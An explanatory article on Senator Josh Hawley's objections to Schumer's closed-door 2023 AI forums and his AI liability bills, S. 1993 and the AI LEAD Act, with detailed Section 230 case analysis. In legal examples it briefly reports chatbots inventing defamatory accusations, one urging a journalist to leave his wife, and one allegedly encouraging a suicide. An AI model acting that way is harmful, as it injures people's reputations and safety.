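# Josh Hawley's criticism of Schumer's closed-door AI Insight Forum, and the AI bills he proposed instead

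## What was the AI Insight Forum, and why did Hawley object to it?

The AI Insight Forum was a series of nine private meetings on artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer convened in the United States Senate between September and December 2023. Schumer, a New York Democrat, was then majority leader, the senator who heads the larger party and largely decides what the Senate considers. He wanted the meetings to help senators prepare AI legislation, and he invited the heads of the biggest American technology companies to the first one, on September 13. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and longstanding critic of those companies, said that the executives should testify in public and that Congress should not take their advice on how to regulate their companies.

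Before the forum, Hawley had made his own proposals with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In June 2023 they introduced a bill (S. 1993) to deny generative AI the protection of Section 230, the 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable for content that someone else provides. Five days before the forum, they announced a framework for licensing advanced AI models. Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee that deals with technology, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In March 2026, Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) described him as a possible presidential candidate with one of the toughest anti-AI positions in Congress.

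Much of the quarrel was about procedure. A committee hearing is a formal session, normally public, in which senators question witnesses on the record. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, told the Washington Examiner in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) that some witnesses at a hearing take an oath and that senators "get to ask them tough questions". At the forum, the guests would speak in a closed room while the senators listened.

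### The first forum

Schumer ran the series with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and the New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich. The fullest record is Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, which the website Tech Policy Press updated until December. Miller counted 22 guests at the first forum and reported that around sixty percent, or about thirteen, came from high-profile technology companies. The technology guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla and X, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Other guests included Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, and Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups.

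Each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, according to the Associated Press article *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). With 22 guests, the statements would have taken a little over an hour. Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion. Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt talked about existential risk, Zuckerberg about open-source models, and Bill Gates about feeding the hungry. Arvind Krishna of IBM argued against licensing. Schumer said that everyone raised their hands when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI.

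Published head counts differ slightly. Axios, in *CEOs tell senators*, reported more than 60 senators and 20 technology and civil society leaders. Miller reported more than 65 senators and 22 guests, and the Associated Press wrote of "almost two dozen" guests. The senator counts are compatible. The better guest count is 22, because Miller was compiling a database of attendees and 20 looks like rounding. Reports of the meeting's length vary more. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, described a three-hour meeting, but the hosts called it an all-day event, and Miller notes that the second forum lasted three hours, half as long as the first. Confino's figure may cover only the morning session.

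Hawley almost certainly did not attend. He told reporters that he would skip what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and none of the reports mentions him attending, though this evidence falls short of an attendance record. He is also missing from Miller's lists of the senators who came to the last few forums, but few senators were attending by then. The eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, drew only two senators besides the hosts, and the ninth drew five.

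### Schumer's reasons

When Schumer announced the series in June 2023, he said the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was inadequate because AI was technically complicated, kept changing, and involved nearly every committee's jurisdiction at once. He wanted the forums to "supercharge" the committees' work. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (2023) said the event was open to the entire Senate and likewise promised, on the hosts' behalf, that the committees would stay "in the driver's seat" on legislation.

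Schumer's model was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided around $280 billion, much of it to expand American semiconductor manufacturing. He told Axios that AI would follow the same course, with the parties working together and committees drawing on technical information from the forums. The comparison is weak because the CHIPS Act mostly gave money to an industry that wanted it, whereas a law on AI safety would impose duties on companies, some of which would resist. Lawmakers can reasonably rely on an industry's account of its own needs when designing a subsidy, but much less so when writing restrictions.

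Schumer's reasons explain why senators should hear from technical experts together and at length, but not why reporters could not listen. The usual argument for closing a meeting is candor, and there is some evidence for it in this series. People at the fourth forum told Miller that the format let guests speak more freely than they would at a hearing. It also gave the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, a notable amount of airtime, though a labor leader in the room answered him.

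### Hawley's objections

Hawley ran several complaints together in his interviews. They are better taken one at a time, because the evidence for them is uneven.

Hawley's complaint about secrecy is his strongest. "I'm disappointed it isn't happening in public," he told the New York Times. Warren, who did attend, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" and asked why the organizers had barred the press. She and Hawley agree on little else beyond breaking up large technology companies, so it is hard to attribute the objection to partisanship. The facts also support their complaint. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) had to rely on an attendee who spoke anonymously because of the forum's rules. Schumer's office released his opening remarks, and some guests later described their own part, but the public got no transcript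 and no senator could press Zuckerberg or Musk on an answer.

The closed format mattered less because the forum supplemented public hearings rather than replacing them. Three Senate committees or subcommittees held public sessions on AI that same week, including the one Blumenthal and Hawley led on September 12, and the Examiner put the total by the end of that week at around a dozen. Altman had already testified in public in May. The later forums were also somewhat more open, since several guests, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, supplied written statements that Miller could quote.

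Hawley also objected to who was giving the advice. He called the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", the late nineteenth-century period of railroad and oil trusts, and said he did not see why Congress would invite such people to offer "tips on how to help them make more money". The guest list gives his objection a good deal of support. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the research nonprofit AI Now Institute, put the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. Confino observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, for instance, praised open-source AI two months after Meta released its Llama 2 model for free.

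But the executives did not all share the same interests. Krishna opposed the licenses that Microsoft and other companies favored, and Rounds had said before the meeting that the guests "compete with one another". Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic invited, thought the organizers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be". Hawley dismissed the invitations to people outside the industry as a ploy to make the forum look better. Young asked him and Warren to name the people they would add, and called their criticism "unhelpful".

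Blumenthal's comments to the Examiner are awkward for Hawley. Blumenthal said he had met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before the September 12 hearing, and that testimony from executives like Smith had helped inform the framework he and Hawley had just announced. "I'm going to try to learn from whatever source is willing," he said. Hawley's own licensing proposal therefore rested in part on advice from companies that it would regulate. He could fairly answer that those executives had testified in public, under questioning, but then his objection would be to the forum's secrecy rather than to the companies' self-interest. Warren was more careful from the start. She was open to industry input and wanted senators to be able to challenge it.

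Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who took part in the fourth forum, was unhappy with the balance of the first forum's guest list but thought the following ones were more diverse. Still, only 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from labor unions. Miller thought the ninth forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced of all. Its 21 guests included two from civil society groups and one from a union.

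Finally, Hawley charged that the tech CEOs at the forum censor conservatives and would use AI to do more of it. In Fox Business' *Josh Hawley says tech CEOs will 'absolutely' use AI to censor conservatives*, he said they had "tried to rig elections", removed conservatives from social media, and suppressed reporting on the laptop of Hunter Biden, the president's son. Part of this has a factual basis. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about the laptop, which then-CEO Jack Dorsey later called a mistake. The broader claim that platforms censored users at the Biden administration's direction reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The justices ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so they did not decide the merits. Hawley offered Fox no evidence of rigged elections beyond episodes of this kind.

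Even if the whole charge were true, it would not apply to several of the guests. Musk bought Twitter two years after the laptop episode and released internal company files about it. Huang sells chips, and Krishna runs IBM, which has no social network. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who was then investigating whether Meta and Google throttle conservative content, shared Hawley's grievance but still wanted senators to hear from the executives. He called Warren's objection to the format "an odd idea". To support his prediction about AI, Hawley pointed to political bias in ChatGPT, but a slant in a chatbot's answers would not show that its makers planned to interfere in an election.

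Other senators found the day useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said afterwards that she had learned a lot. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the forum was speeding up her committee's work. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, who is at least as hostile to large corporations as Hawley, saw nothing wrong with "having a dialogue and listening". These comments count against Hawley's suggestion that the event had nothing to offer the Senate, but they don't answer his objection to its secrecy, since a senator can learn a great deal in a meeting that the public ought to have seen.

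### What came of the series

Hawley also made a prediction. If the Senate took "positive steps" on AI, he told Fox, "it won't be because of the forum."

The four hosts hoped for quick results, and Schumer spoke of legislation within months. In October 2023 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050), a modest bill that called for reports on data sharing and on AI in finance, and for a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find software flaws. After the last forum, on December 6, Rounds said it was time "for the committees to actually step in".

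In May 2024 the four senators published their conclusions as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its most definite recommendation was at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defense. The roadmap followed the CHIPS model of working out the spending first and leaving restrictions for later. On regulation, the senators mostly encouraged committees to consider or develop legislation, and they attached no bill.

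The clearest example of an AI-related law since then is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on that problem. But Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote the act, and Congress had known about the abuse well before Schumer's meetings, so one could give the forum only a small share of the credit.

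In the fall of 2026, Congress was still arguing about first steps on general AI safety. On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent for a bill to create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. That procedure passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said, among other things, that Congress must not legislate on AI "in a closed manner".

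The prediction has held up, at least for broad regulation, but it supports Hawley's criticism less than it seems to. He implied that the forum would fail because of who attended and who was kept out, yet the public hearings held the same month produced no general AI law either. In September 2023, Jalonick and O'Brien described a more ordinary obstacle: members of Congress agreed that they should legislate but disagreed, often along party lines, about whether to fear the technology or the regulation more.

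### The White House meeting of September 29, 2026

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, technology executives again met political leaders in private. President Trump, several cabinet members and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch at the White House with a group that included Zuckerberg, Huang, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. Musk joined the press briefing afterwards. Nichols (2026) reported in *Johnson's mega-meeting* that Johnson had said only Trump had the "gravitas" to bring them all together. Johnson preferred to let the companies take the lead on their own guardrails.

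The executives and President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding". The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked why the industry should regulate itself.

By the standard Hawley set in 2023, the White House meeting was worse than Schumer's forum. Schumer had invited all 100 senators, along with labor leaders and civil rights groups, and no company left his forum with an agreement. Yet no statement has come to light in which Hawley objects to the closed doors at the White House. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the meeting as closed-door and quotes Hawley at length on AI, but includes no complaint from him about the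 format. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report on his differences with the president, doesn't include one either. He may have objected elsewhere, so this is only modest evidence of a double standard. The two events also differ in that a senator has a claim to question people the Senate invites, but not the president's lunch guests.

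He disagreed on substance. In a Washington Post op-ed on the day of the meeting, he called for mandatory testing of AI models before release, which goes much further than a moral commitment. The next day he chaired a public hearing with sworn witnesses. He had invited Altman, who declined.

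## What would the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act have changed?

S. 1993, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would have added one exception and one definition to Section 230. It would probably have changed little in cases where a chatbot generates a false statement about someone, because the companies' claim to protection was already weak. It would have changed much more for services that help people write, edit or share their own material, which the sponsors hardly discussed.

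### How Section 230 works

The main protection, in subsection (c)(1) of *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), bars courts from treating a website or other "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. The same rule protects users who pass on what someone else wrote.

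Most disputes are therefore about who provided the content. The statutory definition, which Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) reproduces, covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A post can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped to develop it has no protection even if the idea came from a user. To decide whether a company helped too much, many courts ask whether it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of Roommates.com. A federal appeals court protected the site's open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, but not the search and email systems that the company had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

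Subsection (c)(2)(A) separately protects a service from liability for restricting content it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", provided it acts voluntarily and in good faith. Good faith is a question of fact, so this defense can be slow and expensive to prove. Companies sued over removals usually win under (c)(1) instead, often on the complaint alone.

Subsection (e) lists the exceptions. There are five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, and one of them covers federal criminal prosecutions.

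### The text of S. 1993

The bill would have added a sixth exception to Section 230, paragraph (e)(6). Under it, (c)(2)(A) would have been the only part of Section 230 that could limit a civil claim or criminal charge against the provider of an interactive computer service if the conduct at issue "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. Hawley and Blumenthal defined generative AI in *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data a person provides.

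The bill would have removed a defense without creating a new ground for suing. Senator Josh Hawley's office promised in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) that the bill would "empower" injured Americans to sue AI companies, and Axios also reported in *First look* that it would allow such suits. But a plaintiff would still have to prove every element of a claim under some other law, such as defamation or product liability.

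Courts now ask whether a company contributed to what made the content unlawful. Because (e)(6) of the bill uses the word "involves", they would have asked only whether the company's AI played a part, even an innocent one, in the conduct.

Other parts of the bill would have changed less than they seem to. Section 230 was never a defense to federal criminal charges, so the bill would have newly allowed only state prosecutions. The existing exception for sex trafficking claims already has the same carve-out for (c)(2)(A), as PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* shows. Neither the bill nor that exception preserves (c)(2)(B), which protects companies that give other people the technical means to block objectionable material. A company selling a parental filter built on a language model would have lost that protection, probably because the drafters borrowed the older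 wording.

### Three examples

If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the company already has little basis for claiming Section 230 immunity, because nobody else provided the accusation. Chris Cox, the former California congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The company's best counterargument is that a chatbot only recombines other people's text in response to a prompt. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT works much like a search engine and deserves the same protection. But by January 2026 she was telling Reason that AI providers are at least partial creators of the output and so fall outside Section 230.

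Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is a real case of this kind. Starbuck, a conservative activist, listed 22 statements by Google's AI that he calls fabrications, including accusations of rape and a criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice. Actual malice, which public figures must prove, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments in July without mentioning Section 230. Under S. 1993, Starbuck would still have to prove defamation, which can be hard. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT fabrication, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in the circumstances would not have believed the output.

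The bill would probably have changed the result if a search engine's AI accurately summarized a false web page. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that Google's search results wrongly suggested he had been involved in a child indecency case. A federal appeals court protected Google because its automated edits, such as removing spaces, had not contributed to the alleged libel. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, applies the same reasoning to AI that only aggregates existing information. Under S. 1993, Google would have lost this defense for the AI summary but kept it for an ordinary search snippet repeating the same sentence. That distinction has no obvious benefit for the victim or the public.

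It can be hard to tell whether an AI summary repeats its sources or adds to them, which is the best argument for the bill's simple rule. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reported that customers had canceled contracts after Google searches told them the company had settled a suit by the state attorney general. No such suit existed. According to the complaint, as Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* describes it, none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, so the summary had invented it. In another case, a plaintiff alleged that Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact may have had a source, but the connection between them was new. Under S. 1993, neither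 plaintiff would have had to argue about where the words came from.

The sponsors' example was the deepfake. Suppose a user makes a fake sexual image of a classmate with a platform's editing tool and posts it on the same platform. Existing law leaves room for argument about the platform's role in generating the image. The victim can point out that the company's model drew the picture, and the company can answer that the user chose the victim and gave the instruction. Hosting the image looks easier to defend. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) told the Senate Commerce Committee that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts content its users made with AI. But if the platform counts as a co-creator of the image, it can hardly argue that the image came only from someone else.

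Under the bill, the platform would have lost the Section 230 defense for generating the picture and very likely for hosting it too. If the user had made the picture with another company's software and uploaded it, the platform would normally have kept its protection. This distinction is defensible because a company that supplies both the tool and the audience has more ways to prevent the harm.

Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, may test existing law on this point. A class action filed in January 2026 alleges that xAI failed to prevent the creation and spread of thousands of sexual deepfakes on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). xAI later sought to halt a proposed class action in California and move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

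### The objections from R Street and the coalition

On December 11, 2023, two days before Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, ten organizations wrote to Schumer and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, to oppose it. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, signed and published the letter. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) names TechFreedom, a technology policy group, as the organizer. The other signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the EFF, Americans for Prosperity and Chamber of Progress, so the opposition did not come only from industry.

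The coalition was right that the bill reaches speech users wrote themselves. The coalition's best example is a musician who writes libelous lyrics and has a platform's AI tool sing them. The libel is entirely the musician's, but the platform would lose its (c)(1) immunity because providing the tool is part of the conduct behind the lawsuit. The bill has no exception for a platform that added nothing harmful. Its sponsors spoke of companies "complicit" in deepfakes, but a company could lose immunity under the bill without being complicit.

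The coalition went too far when it warned that a social network could face liability for all its users' posts because it offers predictive text. Paragraph (e)(6) applies only if the conduct underlying the claim involves generative AI. If a user types a libel by hand, an autocomplete feature elsewhere on the site is irrelevant to the claim. Autocomplete may not even meet the definition of generative AI. Read literally, "text, video, images, audio, and other media" covers only systems that can produce all of these, though a court might well treat the list as examples.

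But the coalition had a better version of this argument. A network that uses a generative model to recommend or moderate posts is using generative AI in the ordinary sense, even if the model writes nothing, because the definition depends on what the system is *capable* of. A plaintiff could then argue that the recommendation was the conduct behind the claim. Since users can save AI output and post it later, a platform often cannot tell whether its own tool made a particular picture. Plaintiffs would only have to plausibly allege a connection to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

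That first stage has since become more important. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A platform that loses the point early may now have to litigate the whole case before an appeals court reviews that decision. A vaguely worded exception would therefore burden platforms more than it would have in 2023.

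R Street's own articles are weaker than the letter, mainly because they treat losing a defense as being liable. R Street's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* says Google would be liable for tax fraud if its Gemini model corrected the grammar in a cheat's tax documents, even if Google did not know anything was wrong. But federal tax fraud requires intent, and Section 230 is no defense to federal charges anyway. The article also says smartphone makers would face liability for every picture taken with their devices. But a phone maker isn't providing an interactive computer service when someone takes a photo offline, so it would have no Section 230 protection to lose.

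R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* gives another example, in which a user makes ChatGPT invent a reason why the actor Tony Danza hates puppies, then publishes an extract as fact. The paper concludes that OpenAI would become liable. But a court would first ask whether OpenAI had published anything that a reasonable reader would believe, and the user, having asked for a false story, would not have been misled by it.

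The critics have a good point about the bill's effect on content moderation but a weaker one about its motive. If a platform used a generative model to flag a post and then removed it, the platform would lose (c)(1) protection and have to prove good faith under (c)(2)(A). The signatories suspected that this "may indeed be the intended" result. Hawley had complained about censorship for years, and he did so again when he brought the bill to the floor, according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). But the bill's wording also matches the trafficking exception, which is a more ordinary explanation. R Street warned that the bill could backfire on Hawley, since companies afraid of lawsuits might review and suppress controversial material before anyone saw it.

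The coalition also objected that the bill would expose online services to more liability under state law. It cited a 2023 Texas bill that would have made services civilly liable for letting residents access information that helps them get abortion drugs. Section 230 would have blocked enforcement of such a law. S. 1993 would have removed that barrier where a service's AI was involved in the conduct, leaving the First Amendment as the main protection. Chatbots often answer medical questions, so the change would have mattered in practice. Neither sponsor addressed this effect on state law when introducing the bill.

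### Was the bill needed?

The companies had not been asking for Section 230 protection. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, reminded Sam Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that the law doesn't apply to generative AI. Altman did not dispute this, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said he did not yet know the right answer and that the technology needed a new liability framework, with some responsibility for users and for developers who build on the models. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) reported an apparent consensus that Section 230 should not apply to AI. Altman also told Hawley he thought people could already sue OpenAI under existing laws.

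In early 2024 Hawley said that parents and others harmed by AI "should be able to get into court", and his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves* referred to a "sweetheart government deal" shielding AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with his office's earlier statement that the bill would "clarify" the law. If Section 230 already left AI output unprotected, there was no deal to end. No court had ruled either way, so he could accurately have said only that a company might try the defense and might win.

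Parents have since sued AI companies, and Section 230 has not been the main obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had not raised it as a defense in a case over a teenager's suicide. One person who spoke to the magazine took this as "kind of a recognition" that the defense was probably not valid. A Florida suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. S. 1993 would not have affected either argument.

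The most direct ruling on AI output came in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors said that swindlers had used Facebook ads to push up the price of a Chinese penny stock before selling their own shares, and that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta". The same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over similar scams, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads.

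Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one way of reading *Bouck* is that Section 230 covers material a model repeats verbatim but not what it newly creates. That is close to the distinction the sponsors said they wanted, and the judge based it on the 1996 text. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. In June Seeborg held that if Meta had helped to write the ads, the case was about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. S. 1993 would not have changed either ruling, because the plaintiffs won the March ruling without it and the June ruling rested on a different statute.

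*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. The judge was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and his decision does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. Appeals courts can't settle the question when defendants leave Section 230 out of their motions, as Google did against Starbuck.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued to the Commerce Committee in March 2026 that Section 230's text plainly excluded a model's own output from immunity, but that courts could not be trusted to keep reading it that way. His example was *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision. Before Section 230, a distributor that knew it was passing on harmful content could be liable for it. The *Zeran* court read the new law as ending that liability, and later courts extended the immunity further. Carson wanted Congress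 to act before something similar happened with AI, and he endorsed a later bill by Hawley and Durbin. A month earlier, the EFF had advised Congress to let courts work through the gray areas case by case.

Carson's worry is reasonable, since appeals courts have already protected search engines and a company could still persuade an appeals court that its chatbot works the same way. But that is a reason for a narrower bill than S. 1993. Congress could have made companies responsible for what their models add to a user's or a third party's words, which would have settled the chatbot cases without exposing the platform that sang the musician's lyrics to liability.

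## Why did the immunity bill fail, and what did Hawley propose next on liability?

S. 1993 never came to a vote. On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it by objecting. Hawley's later bills go beyond taking a defense away from AI companies. They would give people new grounds to sue the companies, and the latest would also let prosecutors charge them.

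### Why Hawley used unanimous consent

A Senate bill normally goes to a committee, which can hold hearings on it and amend it. S. 1993 went to the Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it and stayed there. ProPublica's *S.1993* lists no later action. Neither sponsor led that committee, and Hawley, as a member of the minority party, did not control the floor schedule.

Unanimous consent could get past both obstacles. Any senator, including one in the minority party, can request it on the floor. Hawley's request would have taken the bill from the Commerce Committee and passed it in a single step.

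The Senate often uses this procedure for bills that no senator opposes. Party staff usually check beforehand whether anyone would object, a practice known as hotlining. *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, published by Techdirt, a technology blog that had spent weeks attacking S. 1993, mentions rumors of two planned hotlines the week before and another on the Tuesday night. If the rumors were right, Hawley probably expected resistance when he went to the floor. But he lost little when the request failed, since the bill stayed in committee and an opponent had to explain himself in public.

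The result shows little about what the rest of the Senate thought. Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* describes the Senate rejecting a motion to force a vote, but there was no vote. Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023) notes that only Cruz objected on the floor, and one objection was enough to block the bill. Techdirt had heard that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, might object too, and that no Democrat wanted to.

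### The exchange on the Senate floor

Hawley began by asking whether the biggest technology companies would stay "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do", according to the Congressional Record (2023). He described a Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist to leave his wife, and a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. He said the bill contained no regulation and would only make AI companies "liable like any other company". His example was Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued.

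This was a poor description of the law. As Techdirt pointed out, Section 230 is not reserved for big companies, and it doesn't cover a company's own words. Techdirt also asked what the journalist could have sued Microsoft for, since a chatbot breaks no law by professing love. The suicide is a better example for Hawley. Techdirt thought holding a chatbot responsible for a death would be "a huge leap", but parents have since brought such cases. They did so without S. 1993, although Hawley had told the Senate that parents could not even get a hearing in court.

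Cruz, the ranking member of the Commerce Committee, first objected that the committee had not debated the bill, taken testimony on it or marked it up. He contrasted it with an earlier bill on websites that profit from sex trafficking, which had 70 Senate cosponsors and passed after long debate with two votes against. Hawley never answered this objection. He could have replied that six months had passed without a hearing, but Cruz's point was still a good one, because senators could have used a markup to address the outside coalition's complaint that the bill covered speech that users wrote themselves.

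Cruz also argued that lawsuits would endanger America's lead over China. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over twice as much as in the rest of the world and 14 times as much as in Chinese companies. These figures show a lead, but not that legal immunity produced it, since investors committed the money when no court had decided whether Section 230 covered AI. Cruz had also just said that China pays for AI through government-directed funds, which startup investment figures may not include. Hawley didn't challenge any of this. He said he was "all for innovation" as long as it didn't kill children, but he didn't address how much the lawsuits would cost.

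Cruz feared that repealing "large chunks" of Section 230 would increase censorship, presumably because companies afraid of being sued would take down more posts. S. 1993 would have added only one exception to the law, but that exception was broad enough for his concern to apply. Hawley did not address that concern directly. According to the Congressional Record, he replied that platforms already censored people under existing law, and he cited *Missouri v. Biden*, which reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. He also complained that users could not sue a platform for breaking its own terms of service when it removed their posts. His bill would have helped those users only where generative AI had played a part in the removal.

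Cruz instead proposed that companies lose Section 230 immunity when they censor speech, which would give them a reason to leave posts alone. Techdirt was too confident when it argued that this was "obviously unconstitutional" because it would compel websites to carry speech. Congress would be withdrawing a benefit, not ordering anyone to publish, although courts sometimes strike down conditions of this kind too. The proposal had little to do with Hawley's examples. A chatbot that encourages a suicide isn't censoring anyone, so its maker would have kept whatever immunity it had.

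Hawley recalled Cruz telling a Judiciary hearing that Congress could look for a thousand ways to regulate technology companies or could just let people have their day in court, and he asked Cruz why AI would be any different. Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) presents "open up the courtroom doors" as Hawley's retort, but on the floor he was paraphrasing Cruz. Cruz said he was still "quite open" to using liability in a "focused and targeted way", but he opposed "unleashing trial lawyers to sue the living daylights out of every technology company".

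Hawley replied that Congress could start by treating these companies like all others. This only partly answers the objection, because his bill would have removed a defense for a whole technology, while Cruz wanted to punish specific behavior. A bill about chatbots that encourage self-harm would have met Cruz's standard and covered Hawley's worst example, but neither of them proposed one that day.

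Cruz offered to work with Hawley on the bill, but nothing came of the offer. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists S. 1993 as dead, with its referral to Commerce in June 2023 as the last action. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so it expired no later than January 3, 2025. There is no known reintroduction, and the liability bills Hawley has sponsored since then work differently.

### Treating AI as a product

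Hawley had recommended S. 1993 to the Senate in 2023 partly because it set no new standards, but the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Dick Durbin at the end of September 2025, does set one. It would classify AI systems as products, so people could bring product liability claims over harm the systems cause. One ground for a claim, quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), is a developer's "failure to exercise reasonable care" when that failure is a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a close enough cause for the law to count. This is a negligence standard, so the plaintiff would not have to show that the company intended harm or even knew about the danger.

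Developers are the main targets. A business that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused that system.

S. 1993 would have stopped an AI company from citing Section 230 when sued by the parents of a teenager whom its chatbot had encouraged to commit suicide. But the parents would still have needed a claim under some other law, and the company could have argued that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, not a product. The AI LEAD Act would treat the chatbot as a product and give the parents a federal claim. They would still have to prove that the company's carelessness led to the death.

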